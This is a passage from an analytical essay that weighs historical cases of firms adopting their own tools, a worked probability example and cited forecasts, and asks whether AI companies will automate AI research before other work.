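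Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a company may hide its most useful tools. IBM let Darringer's team publish its work on synthesis after only three chips, and he suspects the company didn't yet appreciate what the program could do. If it had, he might have had more trouble getting permission. It is therefore hard to say whether the record contains too many early adopters or too few. The published accounts probably make the tools look better than they were, because the tools' builders wrote many of them.

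### How much early use should change anyone's mind

Even perfect evidence that AI companies adopt their own tools early would say little about whether they will automate AI research before most other work. An invented calculation shows why. Suppose that AI companies are early adopters in 80% of the possible worlds where they automate AI research first, and in 60% of the worlds where they don't. Somebody who starts out thinking the two outcomes equally likely can imagine 100 worlds of each kind:

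- In the worlds where AI research comes first, 80 have early adoption.
- In the other worlds, 60 have it.
- Early adoption therefore leaves 140 possible worlds, and AI research comes first in 80 of them, or about 57%.

Early adoption raises the probability that AI research comes first from 50% to 57%. The evidence is weak because companies have other reasons to adopt early, such as finding bugs, so early adoption is common either way. The estimate assumes a 60% chance of early adoption if AI research doesn't come first. The past cases support a fairly high figure, since the makers were early in five of the eleven and none went on to automate most of its own work before everyone else's. If the figure were 20%, the same observation would raise the probability to 80%.

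A lack of early adoption would have been more informative. With the original figures, it would occur in 20 worlds of the first kind and 40 of the second, which would cut the probability to 33%. AI companies' heavy use of their own agents removes one good reason for doubt but doesn't add much support.

Three independent pieces of evidence of this strength would bring the probability to about 70%, but the historical cases aren't independent. Bell Labs used IBM's computers, Intel designed chips on them, and people at rival firms discussed their design programs at the same conferences.

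### If AI does a growing share of the work

Chan and colleagues offer the best argument against relying on these precedents. They accept that past technologies also had feedback loops, but think AI may contribute more to its successors. Earlier tools did certain steps and left the rest to people. If AI takes over a growing share of the steps, each advance will speed up more of the work than the last.

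To see how much this matters, suppose two tools each do 30% of a job at twice human speed, and their speed doubles with each new version. One tool's share of the job stays at 30%, while the other's rises by 20 percentage points per version.

| Version | Speed of the tool | Speed of the whole job, 30% share | Speed of the whole job, growing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1.2× | 1.2× (30%) |
| 2 | 4× | 1.3× | 1.6× (50%) |
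| 3 | 8× | 1.4× | 2.6× (70%) |
| 4 | 16× | 1.4× | 6.4× (90%) |

By the third version, the first tool has almost stopped helping, while most of the second tool's benefit is still to come. After two versions, the difference is still easy to miss in the records most companies keep.

Whether AI's share will keep growing is uncertain. Chan and colleagues point out that in 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. If recent trends continue, AI will be able to do projects lasting several months by mid-2028. But Chan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that took the company's experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

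If AI comes to do almost the whole job, Engelbart's laboratory will no longer be a useful guide, because its tools left nearly all the thinking to people. The compiler that compiles itself will not be a useful guide either, because an AI system, unlike a compiler, might think of the next optimisation. Chip makers needed more designers as chips became more complex, but AI could supply the extra labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day, which would equal the work of 20 million researchers if a day of research takes 500,000 tokens. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

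The argument is about what happens once AI can do the research, so it doesn't change the historical evidence on whether makers automate their own work before their customers do. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI companies to automate software research before chip design or chip production, partly because they have direct access to their own workflows. AT&T and the American machine tool builders had the same access. A stronger reason is that software research produces results sooner, since training a new model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

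The chip industry is also a poor guide to the speed of feedback in AI software because the wait is shorter for software. Both sustained feedback loops in the historical cases ran through factories, and an AI company can improve its software without building one. It would still have to wait for training, and each advance would still tend to take more effort than the last. Davidson and colleagues give about a 50% chance that feedback from software alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating after full automation, and about 75% if chip technology improves too. Neither estimate accounts for human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

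Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks those will be. In the past, the obstacle was sometimes a dull step next to the one engineers had automated, as at IBM, where clerks had to code logic diagrams.
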